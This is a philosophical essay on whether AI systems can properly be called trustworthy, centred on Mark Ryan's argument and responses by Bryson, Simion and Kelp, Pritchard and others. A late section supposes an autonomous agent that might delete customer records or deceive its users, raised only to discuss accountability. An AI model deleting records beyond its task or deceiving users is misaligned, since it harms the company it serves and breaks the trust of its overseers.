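Ryan presents affective accounts of trust as allowing the trusted person to have other motives besides goodwill, as long as goodwill is prominent. A friend, for example, should keep your secret because he cares about you or respects your privacy, not because telling it would get him into trouble.

Ryan accepts that developers might program AI to have motivational states, to work out what a situation calls for, and to imitate an emotional reaction. He denies that AI can feel the satisfaction or suffering that comes with caring. Following Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, he argues that if an agent cannot consciously feel anything, it is hard to see how anything could matter to it. An AI system might act exactly as a caring person would, but care would not be its motive.

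This argument is convincing for anyone who accepts an affective account of trust and thinks that AI feels nothing, but Ryan says little to support the second claim. He writes that artificial agents act on criteria from their design or rules from their development, but this describes a hand-written program better than one that has learned from data. It also wouldn't settle whether either kind of program feels anything.

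The affective account is open to doubt. If we can trust strangers without presuming goodwill, AI's lack of goodwill does not show that we cannot trust it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes how philosophers have had to amend the account. Jones introduced her early condition about being counted on because people sometimes resent being counted on without resenting being thought kind. Zac Cogley added that people who trust believe the other person *owes* them goodwill, which excludes the confidence trickster, who does not believe this. Cogley's amendment brings the affective account close to the normative one, and it again makes the argument that AI cannot be trusted depend on whether a machine can owe anyone anything.

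Organisations raise a further difficulty. Ryan accepts that people can trust a company, but a company has no more feelings than a computer does. One could say that trusting a company affectively just means trusting its employees, who do have feelings. Ryan mentions this view and the view that organisations are objects of trust in their own right, but he does not choose between them. A normative account would better explain trust in the company itself.

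### Blame

On normative accounts, trustees must understand what the trustor expects and be free to decide whether to do it. Ryan imagines a friend asking him to keep a secret, which turns out to be a kidnapped politician in the friend's basement. Telling the police would violate the friend's trust but would be the right thing to do. Trustees must also be "an appropriate subject of blame" if they breach trust, a condition Ryan takes from C. Lord.

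Much of his discussion is about who else might be to blame when AI causes harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what they do to take responsibility for it. Ryan replies that companies have always had a duty to ensure their products do not harm people, and that AI's greater autonomy does not change this. It would be absurd, he argues, for a manufacturer to blame a self-driving car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in its decision-making. Some object that making companies responsible would slow progress. He answers that we should do so if it makes them more careful and their products safer.

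These are good reasons to hold manufacturers responsible, but they do not show that AI cannot be responsible as well. Two parties can both be fully to blame for the same harm, as when a surgeon lets an ill-prepared junior operate and the junior carelessly injures the patient. To exclude AI, Ryan needs to explain what makes it appropriate to blame someone. He only begins to do so when he requires that trustees understand what others entrust to them and choose freely whether to do it.

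Premise 6 is still plausible. When we blame people, we usually want them to explain themselves, apologise and do better, and it would be pointless for a rejected applicant to demand an apology from the job-ranking program. A chatbot is a harder case because it can produce both an explanation and an apology. A defender of the premise would then have to argue that the apology is empty, perhaps because the chatbot does not understand what it did or does not care. Premise 6 would then depend on claims about understanding or feeling, so it would be less independent of premise 5 than it looks.

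### Prediction and motive

Ryan agrees that AI meets all the requirements of the remaining accounts, the rational ones, so he has to show that these are not accounts of trust. His best evidence is a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but if they know why he treats them well, he can only disappoint them, not betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan thinks a rational account implies that they can trust the employer, because it is based only on past behaviour.

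Ryan adds two arguments that draw on O'Neill. People make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust, and grant them amnesties, so trust cannot just be a prediction based on someone's record. And we expect competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but not about whether to trust them.

Neither of these is decisive. Predictions need not rest on past conduct alone, since a government may expect an enemy to keep a treaty because the enemy's army is exhausted, whatever its record. Two people with the same evidence may make different choices because one has more to lose. The treaty example is also hard to reconcile with Ryan's claim that trust involves confidence. Potter's case is better because it shows that motive can matter even when the prediction is secure.

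But it does not apply to every account based on self-interest. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McLeod used it against the view that social constraints, such as contracts and penalties, can by themselves explain trustworthiness. The political scientist Russell Hardin requires more than such constraints. He writes, in a passage quoted by the digital-records research project InterPARES Trust, that I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. You thereby "encapsulate" my interests in yours. The employer in Potter's example does not do this, since he would fire the women if he easily could. McLeod therefore concludes that he is not trustworthy on Hardin's account.

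It is wrong to treat all rational accounts of trust as indifferent to motive. Ryan cites Hardin's book, but only for the idea that one person trusts another to do a particular thing. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Hardin among those who base trustworthiness on the trustee's motive. It has a separate category, "risk-assessment views", for theories on which any motive is acceptable if the risk is low. Potter's case is a good objection to the risk-assessment views, which do not try to distinguish trust from reliance.

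McLeod changes the example to challenge Hardin too. Suppose the employer treats the women reasonably well because he enjoys having sexual daydreams about them and so wants to keep them around. He now encapsulates enough of their interests to count as trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. McLeod infers that Hardin's account also seems to describe only reliability. Lawrence Becker raised a similar suspicion in 1996, when he argued that such "cognitive" trust is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, responds that Becker over-simplifies considerably. Hardin could also point out that his definition covers only my interests "in the relevant matter", so the women might be right to trust this employer with their wages but not with their dignity.

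Even if Hardin is right, his account gives little support for trusting AI. The job-ranking program does not value its relationship with the bank. A recommendation program that a company has trained to keep people subscribed comes closer, because it keeps them by catering to their tastes. But the interest in keeping subscribers is the company's, which, like the daydreaming employer, could satisfy it while neglecting other things that subscribers care about. Ryan's conclusion about AI therefore still holds on Hardin's account, although Ryan's description of rational accounts does not.

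The defensible part of premise 7 is that prediction alone falls short of the richer kinds of trust. If Faulkner is right that predictive trust is also a genuine kind of trust, then Ryan is recommending how to use the word when he refuses to call it "trust", and he needs to show that the looser usage does harm.

### Quasi-trust and mixed networks

Some philosophers allow for trust in machines without claiming that machines have goodwill or deserve blame. Mark Coeckelbergh, who also served on the EU expert group, accepts that artefacts do not meet the usual criteria for trust. But a robot can appear to us as something like another person, which he thinks can lead to "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". Ryan takes this to mean that it does not matter whether AI can be an object of trust, as long as the person trusting it believes that it can. He replies that such trust is misplaced, can deceive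 people about what AI is capable of, and can obscure the responsibility of AI companies.

Coeckelbergh and Ryan are partly answering different questions, since Coeckelbergh asks how people come to relate to robots and Ryan asks whether robots merit trust. One can accept both positions. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* combines them in this way, arguing that with current technology people can trust social robots that are not trustworthy.

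Ryan is less convincing when he says that quasi-trust relates only to the rational account. An elderly man who grows attached to a care robot because it seems to listen to him has not calculated anything. His attitude looks much more like affective trust. This strengthens the worry about deception, because his trust depends on goodwill that he only imagines.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani start instead from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "diffuse, default" trust, which we place in whole zones or groups rather than in chosen individuals. Someone walking through a familiar city, for example, expects strangers to follow the usual practices and hardly thinks about it. Buechner and Tavani argue that this kind of trust can extend to networks of people and artificial agents, with responsibility distributed across the network. One of their examples is an eBay auction, which involves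 technical support staff, financial advisers and developers as well as software.

Ryan answers that eBay's users trust the company, or the people in it, to prevent fraud and run fair procedures, but merely rely on the website to work and on the algorithms to show them relevant products. He sees no reason to let AI "sneak into definitions of trust", however complicated the mixture of trust and reliance becomes.

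Ryan then uses another of Buechner and Tavani's examples against them. A passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular member of staff, and Buechner and Tavani think it would be foolish to tell this passenger that one cannot resent an airline. Ryan takes this to show that the trust is placed in the whole and not in its parts, whether human or artificial.

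That is a good answer to anyone who infers that we trust the software because we trust a network that includes it. But it doesn't show that the software can't be trusted. The passenger doesn't single out the cabin crew either, and the crew can be trustworthy. To distinguish the crew from the software, Ryan has to return to his claims about goodwill and blame. He also says that when an AI system in such a network harms someone, its developers or users have breached trust because they did not implement adequate procedures. This leaves open the case where the procedures were adequate and the system still caused harm.

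### The limits of the argument

Ryan discusses only narrow AI, which he defines as systems for specific or limited tasks. He does so because the EU expert group focused on it and because AI with general human abilities was still speculative in 2020. Chatbots that can write software, translate a contract and discuss a medical diagnosis do not fit this definition well. The argument may still apply to them, because its main premises are about feeling and responsibility, and being able to do more tasks does not obviously give a system either.

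One can accept most of Ryan's argument without ruling out trust in future, more human-like AI. Andrea Pedeferri, who summarised Ryan for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2021, suggests that the answer to whether we can trust AI could be "not yet". Consciousness might change how AI fares on the three accounts of trust, although Pedeferri adds that a conscious AI would not necessarily be a moral agent. Margit Sutrop, whose objections to the EU Guidelines Freiman reviews alongside Ryan's, also allows for direct trust in a human-like AI.

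Ryan does not object to trusting the people and organisations that develop and use AI. He wants more attention to whether they are trustworthy, and would call the systems themselves "reliable". Freiman calls this general view the "anthropocentric view of trust" and distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, which Ryan holds, only people and institutions can be trusted. In the weak version, someone who crosses a bridge can be said to trust the bridge, but they are also trusting the people who built and maintain it. A supporter of the weak version could keep the term "trustworthy AI" and still agree with Ryan about who is responsible for a failure.

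## Accounts on which an AI system can be trustworthy

To answer Ryan's argument, defenders of "trustworthy AI" have to either find something in a machine that can take the place of goodwill or commitment, or explain how trust based only on prediction differs from reliance. Philosophers have tried both, and some have instead applied the term to the whole group of people and machines involved.

### Relying without checking

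One proposal bases trust on prediction and adds only that the trustor stops checking. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, whose account Durán and Pozzi review, apply it to a doctor who starts using an AI system that recommends treatments. The doctor first evaluates the recommendations to judge how accurate the system is. Once satisfied, the doctor relies on it without looking for further evidence, which they call "simple trust". A fuller kind of trust adds the belief that the system is trustworthy. The proposal makes McLeod's observation that monitoring displaces trust part of the definition of trust.

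Durán and Pozzi object that reliance doesn't need constant monitoring either. Few people inspect a lift's cables before getting in, yet most would say they rely on the lift. Simple trust is also a fact about the doctor, not the system, since a doctor can stop checking even a bad system.

Aiming for this attitude might even be dangerous. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) discuss the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's similar view that trust is an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who concentrates on the next move and forgets about the rope. They reply that people who deploy or regulate AI have no right to ignore what it does, especially when it sorts people into categories, because such systems can reinforce existing biases. They conclude that the goal of trustworthy AI may be either irresponsible, if trusting means not questioning, or incoherent,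 if trusting requires the trustee to have social capacities that machines lack.

The charge of irresponsibility depends on treating trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. An engineer can try to make a rope that climbers would be right to forget about, and still inspect it after every climb. Rathkopf and Heinrichs come close to granting this, since they are happy for most people to ignore AI as long as the institutions that manage it deserve trust. The bank's recruiters, for example, could reasonably stop checking the job-ranking program if someone competent still audited it. On this view, developers and auditors have to check more when users check less.

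### A separate kind of trust

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) look for a middle way between mere reliability and human goodwill. They ask what the term "trustworthy AI" is useful for, rather than choosing a theory of trust and testing machines against it. Because accuracy and robustness fall under only one of the seven requirements in the EU Guidelines, they infer that the term's purpose is to combine reliability with ethical concerns such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which has matched or beaten doctors in tests. Some of these programs perform significantly worse on dark skin, and a good overall score can hide this.

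Zanotti and colleagues propose two concepts, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. Both require the trustee to be reliable, but also require an ethical element that gives a vulnerable trustor some assurance. If your colleague Jessie holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, Jessie's moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose gives you some assurance, although Jessie might still get distracted. Zanotti and colleagues think that fairness, transparency and human oversight can give similar assurance to people whom an AI system affects. Their concept of trust in AI does not require goodwill, so it can apply to machines, which have none. They do not extend it to lifts and thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque than AI systems.

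This fairly describes what the EU expert group was trying to do, but it is less clear that the result is a kind of trust. People can rely on a program to treat men and women equally, just as they can rely on it to be accurate. Zanotti and colleagues' claim that reliability is not enough depends on their taking it to mean good performance at a narrow task. They also claim that the notion of reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, but a climber who relies on a rope is very vulnerable.

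The guarantee is the hardest part to apply to machines. Jessie's obligation reassures you, but a fair program has no obligation to stay fair. If an update makes the job-ranking program biased, the company, not the program, has broken a duty.

Zanotti and colleagues consider the worry about responsibility. A critic might suggest keeping the word "reliance" for machines and adding ethical standards to it, so that nobody thinks the machine has taken over human responsibilities. They answer that this would encourage people to treat ethics as a design problem, which would itself remove responsibility from humans. But designers also build in fairness and transparency, so their own concept carries the same risk. Their account allows developers to be fully responsible but does nothing to ensure that they are. In a footnote, they mention that "trustworthy AI" could instead be treated as a metaphor,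 based on the features that AI shares with trustworthy people. That would avoid the charge that the term is nonsense without adding a second concept of trust, and it seems simpler.

### Obligations without feelings

Others think machines have a weak form of what Ryan says they lack. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues argue that AI has minimal agency, and give the example of a Berlin key, which can't be removed from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make people lock up, they call it an agent in a weak sense, and they think the same of AI systems. They even speak of a system's intentions, which we have less reason to trust if the system discriminates. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations we have of people we trust. They seem right, since if the lock failed and a burglar got in, nobody would hold the key responsible,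 and its agency wouldn't make the locksmith any less responsible.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give an account of trustworthiness that does not require agency or feelings. They object that guidelines list properties such as safety, fairness and explainability without explaining what makes these the right properties. On their account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

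A thing's *design function* is what its designer intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is what earlier things of its kind did that benefited people and that helps explain why the kind still exists. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. The two functions can conflict, as when a company designs a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the simplest tumours. The program works as its designers planned, but programs of this kind exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function in such conflicts, so they count this program as less trustworthy than a normal one.

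On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees. An AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations that its functions give it for that task, and it is more trustworthy the closer it comes to this. The context of a conversation determines which tasks matter and how close a system must come for us to call it simply "trustworthy". This would explain why different systems need different properties. A credit-scoring program should be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. Simion and Kelp argue that a diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients, because most would understand little of the explanation.

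They also use AI to criticise Hawley's view that trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A self-driving car that had no commitment to drive anyone anywhere would break none, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Under their alternative, a company could not defend a bad product by saying that it worked as designed or that the company had promised very little.

The most damaging objection concerns functions that are bad for people. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that the account works well for AI that detects cancer but doubts that it extends to AI systems whose function is not to represent facts. YouTube's recommendation program, for instance, exists because it keeps people watching. If this kind of function creates no relevant obligations, the program can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. If it does create them, the program could be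 maximally trustworthy while promoting conspiracy theories.

In their reply, *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that the program may be trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it to a gangster who is a trustworthy gang member to the extent that he swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how we should use the program, but don't affect how trustworthy it is. They also reject deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice such as hiring. They point out that machines have replaced people in factories too, and that it seems implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

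The reply is consistent, but it makes the account much less useful to guideline writers. If the bank keeps its job-ranking program because it saves recruiters' time, the program could be trustworthy at saving time even if it ranked women below equally qualified men. Fairness would count only if it helped explain why such programs continue to exist.

It is also doubtful that functions create the right kind of obligation. Fei Song objected that the account implies that machines can betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that this may not be so strange. They think trust differs from reliance because we hold those we trust to what they ought to do, whereas we merely predict what we rely on. An AI system's functions determine what it ought to do, so we can hold it to that. But a heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that stops has not wronged its owner. Letting someone down in Baier's sense means failing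 to do what one owed them, and a system's function does not show that it owes anyone anything. The hospital and the developer owe the patient a careful diagnosis, while the program is only supposed to produce one. Kelp and Simion's account therefore leaves the developer's moral duties intact, although readers told that a machine has "obligations" could easily think otherwise.

### Trusting the people around the machine

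Some philosophers direct the trust at people, since people are the ones who owe the patient something. Durán and Pozzi discuss one such view, Philip Nickel's. When a doctor lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, the doctor gives it some of their own discretion and expects it to work as it should. Nickel holds that the program is the object of a moral obligation, but that its designers and developers bear the obligation, and the doctor trusts them "through" the program.

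Durán and Pozzi reply that this looks like ordinary trust in the developers. Sutrop accepts that conclusion and argues that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi worry about this view because developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do, so it may be unclear whether a misdiagnosis is a breach of trust by the developers. But we can trust developers to test a system, watch for failures and fix them without expecting them to foresee every failure.

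Another option is to apply the term to people and machines together. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it acts with goodwill and every machine works reliably. The recruiters at the bank might mean well, and the program might accurately predict who will stay longest in the job, but together they might shut out parents who have taken career breaks. So we cannot assess a network by inspecting each part separately.

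Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, propose a network account in response to the EU's AI Act. They see a tension between the Act's language and the legal view that an instrument cannot possess trust. Because the terminology is now established, they extend it to artefacts by analogy and treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations, not of the artefact alone. Humans still have a fundamental role in this network, so the account still includes developers, but it does not by itself divide responsibility between them and others. A rejected applicant who learns that the network around the job-ranking program is untrustworthy still needs to know whether the company, the bank or an auditor made the mistake.

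Another account starts from human vulnerability. In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, Stamboliev (2026) introduces "democratic trustworthiness", which concerns the protection of citizens more than the expectations of users. Stamboliev considers accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness necessary but not sufficient, and draws on Hardin's idea that a trustworthy party encapsulates our interests in its own. This account suits the job applicants, who never use the program but depend on what it does. The recruiter who uses it could be satisfied even if it ignored the applicants' interests completely.

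Software does not encapsulate anyone's interests in Hardin's sense, so the proposal makes more sense as a demand on the bank, the developer and lawmakers. It also needs an account of who must do what, because we can know that applicants are vulnerable without knowing who has to protect them.

### Distrusting a machine

People say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route and do not trust their robot vacuum to clean properly. Kelp and Simion think that anyone who denies that we can trust artefacts has to explain why we constantly talk as if we do. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) instead asks what we need a concept of trust to do and which version of the concept does it best, a method philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. Viehoff wants the concept to distinguish trust from reliance, have explanatory strength, fit people's emotional responses, and account for distrust.

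A concept of trust that applies only to agents has clear advantages for the first and third of these tasks because it explains why betrayal differs from disappointment. Viehoff argues that critics of "trustworthy AI" have overlooked the fourth task. If we cannot properly trust machines, we cannot properly distrust them either, so we lose a way of criticising them.

A program that ranks women too low every time is, in one sense, very reliable, so "unfair" is a better criticism of it than Ryan's "unreliable". Saying "I distrust the bank" also identifies someone who can do something about the problem. Still, applicants may have good reason to be wary of a program before they know who made it or what is wrong with it, and their distrust might lead them to investigate its maker. So Viehoff is probably right that a wide concept of trust can help to hold developers responsible. But it helps advertisers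 as much as critics, because it also lets a company call its own program trustworthy.

Viehoff also considers how to choose a concept when people's stated understanding of it differs from how they use it. This applies to "trustworthy AI" if readers think the term implies goodwill, which its official definitions leave out. Whether the wide concept is worth having then depends partly on how common that misunderstanding is.

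In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Duncan Pritchard (2026) uses the wide concept to criticise AI. He agrees with Ryan that we should not trust such systems the way we trust people, and holds that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what they tell you. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because the job requires it. The lessons are accurate, but pupils who discovered the teacher's real views might feel betrayed. Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet this condition because it imitates human thought without understanding the words it produces, and so believes nothing. He calls this the general consensus but acknowledges some dissent.

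We also trust objects, such as parachutes. Pritchard's standard for this trust is *safety*, which means that the outcome we want could not easily fail to occur. Safety differs from reliability, which is a high rate of success. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but it is unsafe if a flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard thinks that knowledge requires safety too. If you conclude from the long odds that your lottery ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you do not know that it has lost, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently.

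According to Pritchard, generative AI is a generally reliable source of information but an unsafe one, because it is indifferent to the truth and can easily invent facts or sources. We therefore cannot gain knowledge simply by trusting it, though we can by checking its output. This argument assumes that a machine can be untrustworthy, which Ryan denies. It also supports Viehoff's point about distrust, because "unreliable" would be the wrong criticism of a system that is usually right.

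The parachute example is not decisive, because a 1% chance that a parachute will not open is already far too high. We might reject the parachute for its failure rate rather than its near misses. How easily generative AI goes wrong also depends on the system and the question. A system that invents obscure references may be in no danger of naming the wrong capital of France. Pritchard's argument gives us reason to distrust generative AI for particular tasks, which is a weaker claim than the one in his title.

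Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise a related problem. They think that comparing error rates ignores the possibility of *strange errors*, which people would find wildly wrong and which result from details that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant. For example, an image classifier labelled a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and an AI system in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. We know roughly what sort of mistakes an oncologist makes, but we can't assume that the system's mistakes will be similar, and counting them does not show how bad they are. The system's lower error rate may therefore not be enough reason to believe it over the oncologist.

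This is a good reason not to infer trustworthiness from a single accuracy figure. It is a weaker reason to abandon the term, because one could also require a trustworthy system to avoid strange errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider this requirement, but point out that no amount of testing could prove that a system met it, and that it might exclude some of the most accurate systems. They recommend a careful analysis of errors rather than distrust, which they consider just as anthropocentric as trust.

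Strange errors also affect who is to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers may not be culpable for an error if nobody could have anticipated its nature. The engineers would still be culpable for poor testing, for ignoring the known fact that strange errors happen, or for concealing this from patients. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend compensation schemes that do not depend on finding a culpable party, alongside efforts to hold bad actors liable. Pritchard's advice puts more of the burden on users, who have to check the system's output until developers make the system safer.

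### AI agents that work alone

By 2026, AI agents can work alone for long periods, and developers publish the values they train these agents towards. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent commits to leaving the old records unchanged, and does so even when changing them would be quicker. In the morning it reports that it could not move some of the files.

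The manager who assigned this task did much of what a trustor does. They entrusted the agent with something valuable, left it some discretion, and went home instead of monitoring it. The agent also did well by Hawley's standard, because it was careful about what it agreed to do and then did what it had agreed to.

Developers can test whether an agent behaves as if committed, including when breaking its word would be easier, but such behaviour does not show that the agent is committed to anything. An agent is answerable if others can demand an explanation from it and impose consequences that matter to it. Many philosophers associate trust with being answerable. Koskinen (2023), for instance, observes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that in research on scientific collaboration, relationships of trust are usually thought to require agents who can be held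 accountable.

An agent that had deleted the records could explain what it did and apologise, but it could not compensate the company. Retraining by its developer would look more like a repair than a penalty. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures to keep AI assistants operating ethically and in line with values. Such measures could make an assistant behave better without making it answerable. Ryan's premise that AI is not a fit subject of blame therefore still seems right for current agents.

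His premise about goodwill is harder to assess. Ryan already allowed that AI might imitate care, and training can make the imitation more consistent. But consistent behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, because developers train for it. Zanotti and colleagues accept that an AI system with consciousness, intentions and free will would arguably be trustworthy in the full sense, but regard such systems as conjecture. An agent's ability to work alone overnight does not show that it has any of these traits.

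Pritchard doubts that agents will overcome the problems of generative AI, because developers usually build them as extensions of it. This is a reasonable doubt about whether agents understand what they produce. It is less persuasive about safety, because an agent can check its own work, for example by comparing every record in the new database with the original, and if it does this well, it could not so easily be wrong.

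Published values matter more on Simion and Kelp's account. If a developer designs an agent to be honest, honesty is part of its design function, and an agent that deceives its users fails one of its obligations. Simion and Kelp therefore have a better answer for such agents than for YouTube's recommendation program. But they also hold that etiological functions override design functions. If such agents continued to exist because they finished tasks quickly, and honesty slowed them down, speed would take priority over the published values.

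The developer has also stated these values publicly, and here Hawley's account is more useful. If a developer promises that its agents will be honest, it has an unfulfilled commitment whenever one of them lies. If it says only that it is aiming for honesty, it has committed to less, perhaps to training the agents carefully and admitting when they fall short. Either way, the developer is answerable for its commitment, and the deployer has commitments of its own. If the agent had deleted the customer records, the company could ask the developer why the training had failed, and ask its own manager why the agent had permission to delete records.

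## How calling a system trustworthy could move responsibility away from developers

A developer can be answerable for its commitments and still escape blame if everyone blames the product instead. Ryan thinks the word "trustworthy" encourages this. He writes that calling AI trustworthy would "inappropriately elevate AI, while disavowing the responsibility of those developing and implementing ...". In support, he quotes a 2018 journal article by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued that if we hold an artefact responsible for doing what we designed it to do, we deliberately disavow our responsibility for the design.

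But Bryson was writing about assigning responsibility to a machine, while Ryan is writing about calling one trustworthy. People can call a machine trustworthy without holding it responsible, as they might with an old car. To connect the two, Ryan relies on the normative account of trust, which holds that a trustee must be something that can appropriately be blamed.

### Accountability without trust

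Bryson makes a broader argument in *AI & Global Governance*, a short article that the United Nations University published in November 2018. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being sure what the other will do. She argues that AI is a set of software techniques, so its only peers are other software techniques, which do not trust anything. Her definition is too narrow, since children trust their parents and patients trust their surgeons without being their peers in any obvious sense.

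Bryson puts more weight on a second argument, that nobody should *need* to trust AI. Developers can build it so that we know how likely it is to do its job, and so that we can hold people to account when it causes damage. She rejects the common objection that AI is too complex or too autonomous for this. She argues that we have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though the people in them also learn and act on their own, and their brains are much harder to inspect than software.

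She wants software companies to do the same. They should log who wrote each piece of code, when and why, and which data, software libraries and hardware they used. They should test a system before release, document the tests, and monitor the system in use. If it causes harm, they should be liable unless they can prove they took this care. She uses driverless cars as her example. After every fatal crash up to 2018, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted this, and why it had acted as it did. She accepts that developers don't build all AI to this standard, and thinks regulators should treat software more like other manufactured products.

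This shows that accountability is feasible, but it does not show that accountability makes trust unnecessary. Most people affected by a system can neither keep its logs nor assess them, so they have to rely on honest record-keepers and competent inspectors. In practice, Bryson moves trust from the machine to these people, where Ryan also wants it. Her rule also leaves some victims without compensation, because a developer that proves it took care owes nothing even if its product caused the damage.

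Without such rules, Bryson warns, malicious actors will try to evade liability by blaming a system's characteristics, "such as autonomy or consciousness". Her examples of these excuses do not include the claim that a system is trustworthy. She is especially worried about proposals to make AI systems legal persons. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that would mind these losses as people do. A company could therefore transfer its obligations to an AI "person" that penalties would not deter.

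In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) leave aside the organisations that build AI and ask how a software agent could itself take part in accountability. Drawing on public administration research, they describe three phases of accountability: giving an account, debating it, and reaching a judgement, which may bring sanctions. They add that accountability helps people learn from mistakes and can lead to redress, compensation or steps to prevent a repetition.

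Bryson's point about deterrence applies only to sanctions, so she could accept that a program might usefully explain its decisions and answer questions about them. But a fluent explanation might satisfy an investigator who should also have questioned the program's developer.

### The argument in steps

Ryan does not explain exactly how the word "trustworthy" would shift responsibility. The most natural reconstruction is this:

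1. To call something trustworthy is to imply that people can properly trust it.
2. If people can properly trust something, they can properly blame it for breaching their trust.
3. So to call an AI system trustworthy is to imply that people can properly blame it.
4. Whatever blame falls on the system no longer falls on its developer.

It would follow that calling a system trustworthy implies that its developer is less to blame when the system fails.

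The link between trust and blame holds on normative accounts of trust, but not if trust is only a prediction. It also fails if "trustworthy" is used as the International Organization for Standardization uses it, to describe products that verifiably meet expectations. Even if the link holds, it shows only that the system is the kind of thing people can blame, as any sane adult is, and not that it is to blame for a particular harm.

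The last step is the weakest, because it assumes there is a fixed amount of blame, so that more for one party means less for another. But a surgeon who lets an ill-prepared junior operate is no less to blame because the junior was also careless. We do sometimes blame people less because others were involved, for example when each did only part of the damage, but that is because each contributed less. A developer who trained a system badly has contributed just as much whether or not we also blame the system.

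Compensation covers what an injury cost the victim, so whatever one party pays, the others don't have to. If an AI system could pay, its developers would therefore owe less. But an AI system has no money of its own, which is why Bryson calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company".

Blaming a system does not logically excuse its developer, but it might still help the developer in practice by drawing attention away from them. For example, an investigator who spends a week on the program's code has a week less to read the developer's emails.

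The ambiguity of "responsibility" makes this shift away from developers more likely. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* approvingly quotes the AI researcher Virginia Dignum's view that AI applications are obviously not responsible, and then argues for delegating some responsibilities to them. The two positions are consistent if "responsibilities" means tasks. A bank can delegate the ranking of job applicants to a program and remain fully to blame for how the program does it. But a reader who hears that the bank has delegated responsibility could easily conclude that the bank is no longer to blame.

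### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before "trustworthy AI" became a common phrase, that developers have too little control over learning machines to be blamed for what the machines do. Ryan rejects this argument, but if it is right, developers escape blame whatever we call the machines.

Matthias starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

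Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses a meeting as a result, at considerable cost. The lift's maker could not have predicted the error because the lift had been changing its own settings. The error is not an ordinary defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

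He attributes the error to the lift but does not blame it. He worries that nobody is responsible, whereas Ryan worries that people will hold the wrong thing responsible. The two worries might be connected, since people who can't find a human to blame may be more willing to blame the machine.

Ryan's answer, that companies have always had a duty to make their products safe, draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) argues that talk of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about responsibility and about how technology develops. Johnson observes that people who worry about the gap seem to think the nature of a technology determines who is responsible for it. Yet societies already hold people responsible for things they could not control. Under strict liability, for instance, a producer has to pay even if it took every care.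 Johnson also discusses the view that engineers are responsible for risky products as part of their profession, so that disowning a learning machine would be a serious breach of professional conduct.

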